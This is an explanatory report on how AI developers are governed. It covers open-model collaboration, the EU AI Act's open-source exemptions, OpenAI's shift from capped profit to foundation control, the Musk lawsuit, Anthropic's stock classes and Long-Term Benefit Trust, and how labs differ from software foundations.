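| One company | Llama, SmolLM | The company |
| One research institute | OLMo, Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, with some influence from funders and partners |
| Several organisations | OpenGPT-X, with ten German partners | The partners, within roles set by a grant agreement |
| Volunteers with a nonprofit | Pythia, Poland's Bielik | A core team for the main decisions; volunteers for other work |
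| Volunteers with a company | BLOOM | Working groups, with the company having the final say |

Only about a third of the projects grew out of volunteer communities, and even these limited outsiders' influence over the model itself. BLOOM had more than 1,000 contributors from over 250 organisations. Hugging Face, which coordinated the work, was the only organisation that dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had final authority. Bielik's community built data-collection tools and submitted more than 60,000 survey responses about toxic text, but the founders made the critical decisions about training.

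Part of the reason is that training a large model is one long, expensive process. PyTorch's maintainers can accept small corrections one at a time, but a change to a model's training data may require a new training run, so partners have to agree on the plan before work begins. Training also requires skills that few people have and computers that few organisations have. OpenGPT-X used 800,000 hours of processor time to train its Teuken-7B model, not counting experiments. A developer at EleutherAI, the nonprofit behind Pythia, thought that BLOOM's committees had made the project slow and laborious to run.

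Companies also have reasons to keep the process private. An Ai2 developer said that other labs treat their training methods as "a very closely guarded secret". Copyright worries discourage developers from sharing data. Models also go out of date quickly. The engineer at Ant Group said that many open AI projects disappear after a month or two, which leaves little time for a group of maintainers to form.

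Most collaboration happens after release, when other developers adapt the model. An interviewee from Meta counted about 60,000 modified versions of Llama. These are closer to forks than to contributions, because the improvements rarely go back into the original. Joint maintenance works better for the software around a model. EleutherAI's testing tool has thousands of users in production, and outsiders can add a new test without retraining anything. Some model projects are exceptions, such as RWKV, which the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data Foundation hosts.

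The researchers call it "striking" that safety hardly came up in the interviews. They asked about collaboration, motives and governance, so the developers may have done safety work they had no occasion to mention. The sample also leaves out failed and little-known projects. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which runs one of the projects studied and coordinated another.

### The EU's exemptions for open models

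The EU's AI Act treats a finished AI system, such as a chatbot, separately from the model inside it. It exempts systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or are covered by the rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. A program for sorting job applications is high-risk, for example, so publishing its code would not exempt it.

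For general-purpose models, the Act normally requires providers to prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers of open models can skip both if they meet these conditions:

- The licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model.
- The provider publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use.
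- The provider does not charge for the model.

Providers of open models still need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* quotes the EU AI Act's requirement that this summary be "generally comprehensive" while respecting trade secrets. This is much less than the OSI wants, since nobody could rebuild a model from such a summary.

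The Act does not list the licences that qualify. *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025) includes this gap among the field's open problems. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require users above a certain size to obtain separate permission. Llama's licence would fail because of its size limit. The guidelines allow narrow restrictions on dangerous uses, but the OSI does not.

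A model loses its exemption if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The provider must then test the model against attack, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Protection from theft has little purpose once the weights are public. The Act's preamble acknowledges that other measures may also be harder to take after an open release, so providers need to take most of them before release.

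The threshold is a rough guide to what a model can do. The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly six times its active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Linåker and colleagues nevertheless describe the DeepSeek-V3 series as competitive with proprietary models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

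### The case for and against release

Supporters of open models argue that outsiders can find faults the developer missed. Researchers found that certain unusual tokens made language models fail in repeatable ways, partly because the models had rarely seen those tokens in training. An Ai2 developer told Linåker and colleagues that the finding led to work that improved Ai2's own models. It was much easier to check whether the tokens were rare in the training data when that data was public, so the example supports publishing data as well as weights.

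Open weights also let smaller organisations compete. SCB 10X, the investment and innovation arm of a Thai bank, adapted existing models to Thai because it could not afford to match companies like OpenAI. The Indonesian company GoTo used SEA-LION to build a customer-service assistant that works in Javanese and Sundanese. Organisations that run their own copy keep access if the publisher raises its prices, shuts down or comes into conflict with their government. But they still depend on the publisher for the next model, since few could train one from scratch.

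The main argument against release is that nobody can intervene once someone misuses the model. If the weights stayed private, attackers could still use stolen or resold accounts on closed models, but the company running the model could close those accounts when it found them.

Supporters of open weights often argue that a new model adds little to what attackers can already get. OpenAI made this comparison and found that its retrained gpt-oss model might slightly improve on existing open models in biology. The comparison is reasonable for one release but can mislead over a series. If each of ten releases made attackers 10% more capable than the one before, each step would look small, but together they would make attackers 2.6 times as capable. Publishers can avoid this by deciding in advance how much help with an attack would be too much and testing each model against that fixed limit, whatever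 their competitors have released.

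## OpenAI: from capped profit to a company controlled by a nonprofit

A safety limit that a company sets in advance protects people only if the company keeps to it when money is at stake. OpenAI's founders tried to secure this through its legal structure. In December 2015 they set up OpenAI as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

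The founders had hoped for $1 billion in donations but received about $130 million, far too little to pay for the computers that large models need. A nonprofit cannot sell investors a share of its profits, so in March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could.

### How the profit cap worked

The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm, and its directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors. The capped profit structure limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment, which was 100 for the first investors. One of them who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and if the stake turned out to be worth $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. Employees' profit shares were also capped. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples but never published the full terms.

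A hundredfold return over ten years is about 58% a year, so the cap would cost the first investors nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history. The founders had that case in mind because they thought AGI might concentrate enormous wealth in whichever company built it. However, press reports in 2023 said that OpenAI had agreed to let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would increase a multiple of 100 to about 207 after four years.

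Other rules protected the nonprofit's control. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in the for-profit arm, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In its investment terms, OpenAI advised investors to see their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and much more later, received a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI.

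### The week the board dismissed Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned that day. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision just before the public did. Some investors looked into suing, but they had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns.

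Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter although he had voted for the dismissal. Many employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because the crisis threatened an upcoming sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. A law firm's investigation later found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board in March 2024.

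The board's legal power worked as written, and no court or investor overruled it. But the directors could not keep OpenAI running without its staff, who could have continued their work at Microsoft, which had the money, the computers and a licence to the technology. The staff's threat to leave resembled the Redis fork that Amazon and Google backed, except that only Microsoft could have continued OpenAI's work.

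The directors also weakened their own position by explaining little, failing to prepare the staff or investors, and appointing two interim chief executives in three days. A board with a clear public case and a successor the staff respected might have held out longer. The episode therefore suggests that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board less power when the staff's wealth depends on the company's value and a partner can hire them all. It is only weak evidence that nonprofit control can never work.

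### From capped returns to ordinary shares

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with charitable programmes in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". After discussions with her and with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The company completed a revised recapitalisation on October 28.

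OpenAI justified the change mainly by arguing that it needed far more money than investors would provide on capped terms. The Japanese investor SoftBank, for example, could sharply reduce a planned investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Altman also argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when many strong companies were competing to build it.

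The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, and its investors own shares with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

The foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which only it holds and which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N stock, or create most other kinds of shares that could vote on directors.

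Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can vote to remove them, in which case the foundation chooses the replacement. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, points out that shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share voted and the foundation used its 26% to defend the director, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for removal. New share issues have since reduced the foundation's stake to about 22.5%, which lowers that figure to 86%.

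The table below draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business? | The nonprofit's board | The company's own board and shareholders | Directors whom the foundation appoints |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
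| Do investors' returns have a limit? | Yes | No | No |
| What does the nonprofit own? | Reportedly about 2%, plus everything above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, by press reports of its value | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit | No special right beyond safety approvals and appointing directors |

### What the nonprofit gained and gave up

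The new terms guarantee the foundation a share of whatever OpenAI is worth, but they take away its claim to everything above the caps. A simplified calculation shows when each arrangement pays more. It needs two quantities:

- V is the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for its owners.
- C is the most that investors and employees could receive under their caps.

Under the cap, the nonprofit would get V − C, or nothing if V is less than C. Under the new terms, it gets 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or when V is about 1.35C. Above that point, the nonprofit would get more under the cap.

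OpenAI has not disclosed its caps, so nobody outside the company can reliably estimate C. The $500 billion in the table is only an illustration.

| Value of OpenAI (V) | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

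Nobody knew in 2025 how much OpenAI would eventually be worth, so the probability of each row matters too. Suppose there was a 90% chance that it would be worth $400 billion and a 10% chance that it would be worth $5 trillion. The capped structure would probably pay the nonprofit nothing, but its average payment would be $450 billion, about twice the $224 billion average from a 26% stake. A charity that wanted to make grants soon could still reasonably prefer the shares, because it could sell some of them long before anyone knew how large OpenAI would become.

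OpenAI's argument about raising money also matters here, because V might be higher without the cap. In the example, if OpenAI would have been worth $1 trillion with the cap, it would have to be worth $1.92 trillion without it for the foundation to receive the same $500 billion. If it would have been worth $5 trillion with the cap, it would need to be worth about $17.3 trillion without it for the foundation to do as well. The argument is therefore plausible if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much harder to sustain for the extreme success the cap was meant for.

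The calculation leaves out the warrant, which favours the new terms, and the nonprofit's small earlier stake, which favours the old ones. It also treats C as fixed, although every new round of capped investment would have raised it. For instance, an extra $10 billion invested with a tenfold cap would have put another $100 billion in investor returns ahead of the nonprofit.

Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. California accepted the recapitalisation on the basis that its financial terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain said the stake and warrant together were unlikely to match the expected value of what the nonprofit had given up. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing the caps and the full terms of the warrant.

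### What OpenAI promised California

The California Attorney General (2025) set out the promises the state relied on when it agreed not to object to the restructuring in a memorandum with OpenAI dated October 27, 2025. Delaware obtained nearly the same commitments.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Suppose a new model would bring in $2 billion but might help someone develop a biological weapon. In deciding whether it is safe to release, the directors cannot count the $2 billion in its favour. On other matters they can weigh profit against the mission, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do. Not For Private Gain criticises the stricter rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where a company's commercial interests might also conflict with the public's.

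The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. A contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions in this area. It can demand extra precautions or halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first chair under the new structure.

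The committee's powers rest partly on a board resolution from September 2024. Not For Private Gain called for the board to publish the resolution, since outsiders cannot tell how broad the powers are without reading it. The campaign also doubted that part-time directors could oversee a company with thousands of employees unless the committee had its own full-time staff and outside experts.

The company must give the foundation the research, technology and staff time the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about how much that is, the foundation's board decides. This access could help the committee check the company's safety claims for itself. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

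The foundation has to give California at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to any of these changes:

- a change in who controls the company
- a change to the company's mission
- an amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its other Class N rights
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

The 21 days begin only when the state has all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. This gives the state time to act but not a veto, so if OpenAI went ahead over the attorney general's objections, the state would have to go to court. The foundation's board may also give up its Class N shares. The list does not mention this directly, though it would probably count as a change of control.

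OpenAI cannot withdraw from the memorandum without California's consent, so these promises are firmer than most AI companies' statements about safety, which the companies can revise whenever they like. It is less clear how firmly OpenAI is bound by its charter, a 2018 statement of principles in which it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. The memorandum requires the company to publish the charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed this, but noted that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, to be legally binding.

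### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The foundation's directors are supposed to remove company directors who neglect the mission, but most of them would be judging themselves or their closest colleagues. The memorandum gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who served only on its own board. On a board of eight, the other six could still outvote those two.

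Some of the other safeguards have the same weakness. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they don't work for it and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the company's own board decides who meets that test. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer provides together with outside lawyers. The chair of the safety committee can't sit on the company's board, but all the other committee members can.

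If most of the foundation's directors put the company first, their power over appointments would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special powers to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk. Protection from a takeover can also serve the mission, but the foundation could provide it without ever disagreeing with the company.

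Sharing directors has some advantages. People who attend the company's meetings know more about its models and plans than outsiders would, and staff may find it easier to accept a difficult decision from them. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 were willing to confront management but could not make their decision last. A board made up largely of company directors might be less likely to halt a release, though better able to carry out that decision if it did. The attorneys general can take the foundation's directors to court for ignoring their duties, but must first learn what happened. Not For Private Gain therefore recommended that the attorneys general require written records, made at the time, of how the committee reaches its most important decisions.

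The campaign considered the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal but still contrary to the charity's mission. It objected most to the nonprofit losing direct management of the business and the right to govern AGI. Under the new arrangement with Microsoft, the licence no longer excludes AGI, so the foundation could not keep AGI out of commercial use simply by declaring that OpenAI had built it.

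### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $44 million. He left the board in 2018 after the other founders rejected his proposal to take control. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, arguing that they had broken a commitment to keep it a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them.

Donors usually can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, but Musk argued that his early exchanges with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, a binding arrangement to use his gifts for a particular public purpose. He wanted the court to reverse the restructuring and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations were unconditional and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind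 (The Decoder, 2026).

The trial in Oakland, California, ended on May 18, 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off for his first claim was August 5, 2021, three years before he filed the federal suit. American Bazaar gives the cut-offs for the other two claims as August 5, 2022 and November 14, 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims.

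The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the court did not decide whether the founders' promises had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and had a "substantial amount of evidence" for its answer.

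Musk's companies have another case against OpenAI, due for trial in Texas in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). The companies allege that Apple and OpenAI tried to monopolise the AI chatbot market, a claim that has no bearing on the charity. Apple settled its part of the case in September.

### A very rich charity and a possible share listing

The OpenAI Foundation now has more assets than any other charity in the United States. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing for 2025. At the end of that year, the foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 groups during the year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at year-end.

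That comparison makes the foundation look less generous than it was, because it began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and received its new shares only in late October. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The $1 billion is still only about 0.6% of the assets in the filing. US law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not classed as one. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but set no deadline when it announced the plan.

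The foundation's wealth also gives it a reason not to slow OpenAI down. If the safety committee halted an important release and the share price fell by 10%, the foundation would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. The warrant strengthens this incentive because it pays only if the shares rise tenfold in time. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee toward releasing models quickly. The foundation could reduce its dependence on OpenAI's share price by selling shares and investing the money elsewhere. It would keep its power to appoint directors as long as it held the Class N stock.

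A stock market listing would make such sales easier. In June 2026, OpenAI said it had confidentially filed draft paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It had not chosen a date and warned that "it may be a while", according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the restructuring and the defeat of Musk's lawsuit as clearing the way for a listing. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* reported that executives then considered waiting until 2027 because they were worried about the stock market and the company's growing losses.

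A listing would also let many more shareholders sue the directors for failing to balance profit and the public benefit. While OpenAI is private, Delaware law requires shareholders to hold 2% of the company to bring such a suit, a stake worth about $10 billion in October 2025. After a listing, $2 million in shares would be enough. Those investors could argue that the directors had neglected shareholders' returns when setting prices or choosing products, but not when judging whether a model was safe to release, because the company's certificate of incorporation requires directors to ignore those returns on safety matters.

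## Anthropic's trust, nonprofit labs, and how labs differ from software foundations

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI. Its seven founders had left OpenAI six years earlier. OpenAI's foundation controls its company and owns a large stake in it, so halting a profitable model would make the foundation poorer. At Anthropic, by contrast, the trust that chooses most of the directors has no financial stake in the company.

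### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock, of which only Class A is for sale.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through one share | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
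| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders hold the Class F share through a company called the Founder LLC, and a majority of them decides how to vote it. Four founders can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

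The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their share of ownership. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a new charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. On those figures, the seven founders together own about 10% of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their own stake, but a founder could give away 98% and still help direct the Class F share.

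The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Founders lose their place if they quit, die, sell too many shares or commit a serious enough offence for the others to remove them. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that founders' successors count toward the minimum, so the share could outlast the founders. When the share lapses, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Many companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because only about a third of the seats come up for election each year.

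### The trustees and their directors

The trust has five seats. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees at the time of the filing were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, held the fifth seat until August. Anthropic (2026) had announced his appointment in January. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But if trustees can expect well-paid jobs at Anthropic afterwards, a ban on holding its shares does less to keep them independent.

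Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* that relying on so few people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Ruby Central's directors also choose their own successors, but programmers who disliked their decisions could at least copy the code.

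The trust can fill four of the board's seven seats, but in early October it had filled only three because one of its directors had resigned in May and nobody had replaced him. This left three trust directors and three others, so the trust did not have a majority during those months. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie on the board.

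Trustees also have no direct say over a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the filing, they do not manage the company or set its strategy. A few days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, had described the trust as able to block important decisions. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the trust works through its directors. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required the company to tell the trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. That would give trustees time to press their directors or replace them.

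OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's filing that leaves such decisions to the board. A trust that can only change directors would be slow to influence a release decision, which a company may make in a week.

The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

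### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The required majority would grow over time, as the company's technology became more powerful. The trust's lawyers called this arrangement a "failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

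Outsiders couldn't tell how high that majority was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early essay on the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that, with the terms unpublished, stockholders might be able to overrule the trustees quite easily. The company's charter allowed the trust's special stock to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in October 2026.

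Anthropic published that agreement and the founders' agreement with its filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the new terms as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as they hold the Class F share, and the trust to run it afterwards.

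Suppose the trust's four directors voted to delay a model that the founders wanted to release. The founders would lose the board vote by four to three. They could then try to persuade one of the four, or ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Outside investors could not force the release, which is a gain for the trust. But the trustees oversee the work of the founders and employees, and at OpenAI in 2023 management and staff, with Microsoft's help, reversed the board's decision. Anthropic has given the same two groups a formal vote. Employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so they can't carry out a threat to join one and still use that vote.

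Anthropic's filing also covers the possibility that the trust's share ends up with someone who isn't committed to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but this is weak protection by itself because the new holder could choose most of the directors, who interpret those provisions.

### Insulation from whom?

Anthropic defends the structure as a way to resist short-term pressure. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company says it wanted directors with the right incentives when its decisions would affect people far beyond it. It warns investors in the filing that such decisions may lower the value of their shares. It also gives examples of profit it has given up. It chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety, and it restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong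 hacking abilities. Management made these decisions while Anthropic was private, so they are better evidence of the founders' intentions than of the trust's strength.

Founder control doesn't seem to have hurt investors elsewhere. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. These figures don't measure safety, and founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on extra votes, which could explain much of the gap.

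The usual criticism is that a handful of people hold too much power. If the founders misjudge a dangerous model, shareholders can't correct them, and the trustees can do so only slowly. Academic critics have also warned that a mission body may have too much freedom. Fried and Reiter (2026) named their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, after the ice-cream maker, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000. That board later sued Unilever over the sale of Ben & Jerry's Israeli business. Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but find the same tension in both. It also reports that they noted investors' power to end the trust, which investors still had when the paper was written, before the listing.

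Keeping the trust's terms secret was the least defensible part of the arrangement. For more than three years, Anthropic asked the public to rely on the trust without publishing its terms. It published them when securities law required a detailed filing anyway. loops had argued that a company with a public purpose should publish such terms whether or not the law requires it.

### Nonprofit labs

A lab can avoid shareholders altogether. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2014, and it has relied mainly on his money. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA promised it a further $152 million over five years to build open models for science. Ai2 releases its OLMo models with their weights, code, training data and intermediate versions, so other researchers can trace a behaviour back to the text that caused it.

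EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave lent it computers for its early models. It became a nonprofit in 2023, with donations from companies including Hugging Face and Stability AI. Its Pythia models are small, but it published 154 snapshots of each model taken during training, which let researchers study how abilities develop. EleutherAI researchers led the experiment in which filtering the training data kept dangerous biological knowledge out of a model.

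Labs that keep this independence give up scale. Ai2 trained its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on about 6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta used about 33 times as much computation for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which was about 1,700 times what EleutherAI used for the largest Pythia. The financial gap is wider. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than 5,000 times Ai2's grant.

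Nonprofit labs can therefore set an example of openness and supply models for research, but they can't decide how the most powerful models behave. They also depend on companies for computers, much as PyPI depends on Amazon and Fastly. If a donor stops lending machines, the training run ends, though models already published stay available.

### What a steward of code holds, and what a lab holds

The word "nonprofit" makes the OpenAI Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation sound alike, but they look after very different things.

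| | Software foundation | Commercial lab with closed models |
|---|---|---|
| What does it hold? | A project's name, accounts and money; contributors keep their copyright | Model weights, training methods and contracts for computers |
| Who can leave with a copy? | Anyone | Nobody lawfully; staff can leave with what they know |
| How much capital does it need? | Under $6 million a year in cash for the Python Software Foundation, plus donated services | Roughly $800 billion in computing commitments for Anthropic |
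| Who gains from closing access? | Mainly a member that could sell its own version | Shareholders, founders and staff |
| Who can sue over the mission? | For a charity, the state attorney general; for a trade association, its directors and members | Shareholders with a large enough stake; for OpenAI, also the attorneys general who oversee its foundation |

The right to leave with a copy matters most, because it makes up for faults in everything else. Paid seats give large companies influence over PyTorch, but a board that abused its position would risk a fork. Users of Claude or ChatGPT can switch to a competitor, which sends a commercial signal, but they can't continue with the old model under new management.

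People can fork a lab only by leaving it. Anthropic's founders did this when they left OpenAI, and they had to raise money and train new models from scratch. Very few groups could do that today. The threat of leaving helps keep software stewards in check, but it may weaken a lab's overseers, because staff can also use it to protect a chief executive.

The need for capital explains much of the difference between AI labs and software foundations. A foundation can run on membership fees because contributors' employers pay for the labour, and nobody expects a return. A lab that has to raise billions before it earns anything needs investors who expect a return. Those investors and the staff who own shares gain when customers have to pay for access. The nondistribution constraint, which bars a nonprofit from distributing profits to those who control it, removes that financial motive from a foundation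 but not from its members.

However, a lab can have good reasons to close access. A foundation would be failing at its job if it stopped others from copying PyTorch, but a lab may be right to withhold a model that could help with a biological attack, since it could never take the weights back. Openness alone therefore can't prove a lab's good faith. A lab may keep a model private to protect the public, its revenue, or both, and outsiders can't tell which from the decision itself.

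The public can't ask a court to find out, either. Variant's *AI Governance* explains that even if a shareholder sues, a Delaware court checks only whether the board considered the public benefit, not whether the board weighed it correctly. Anthropic's trust doesn't fill this gap, because its 2023 design let the company and groups of long-standing stockholders enforce it, leaving enforcement to people whose interests the trust exists to balance.

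### Trust in what buyers cannot see

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann offered the best-known explanation of why nonprofits exist. Some buyers can't judge what they get for their money. Someone who pays to feed hungry people abroad never sees the food, and the parents of a small child see little of what happens at a nursery. Hansmann called this problem contract failure. A business could cut quality and keep the savings, but a nonprofit can't distribute profits to the people who control it. This rule, the nondistribution constraint, gives its managers less reason to cheat. Hansmann also listed the drawbacks of nonprofits, which can't sell shares, expand slowly, and give managers less reason to keep costs down. He argued that nonprofits arise where the danger of being cheated outweighs these drawbacks.

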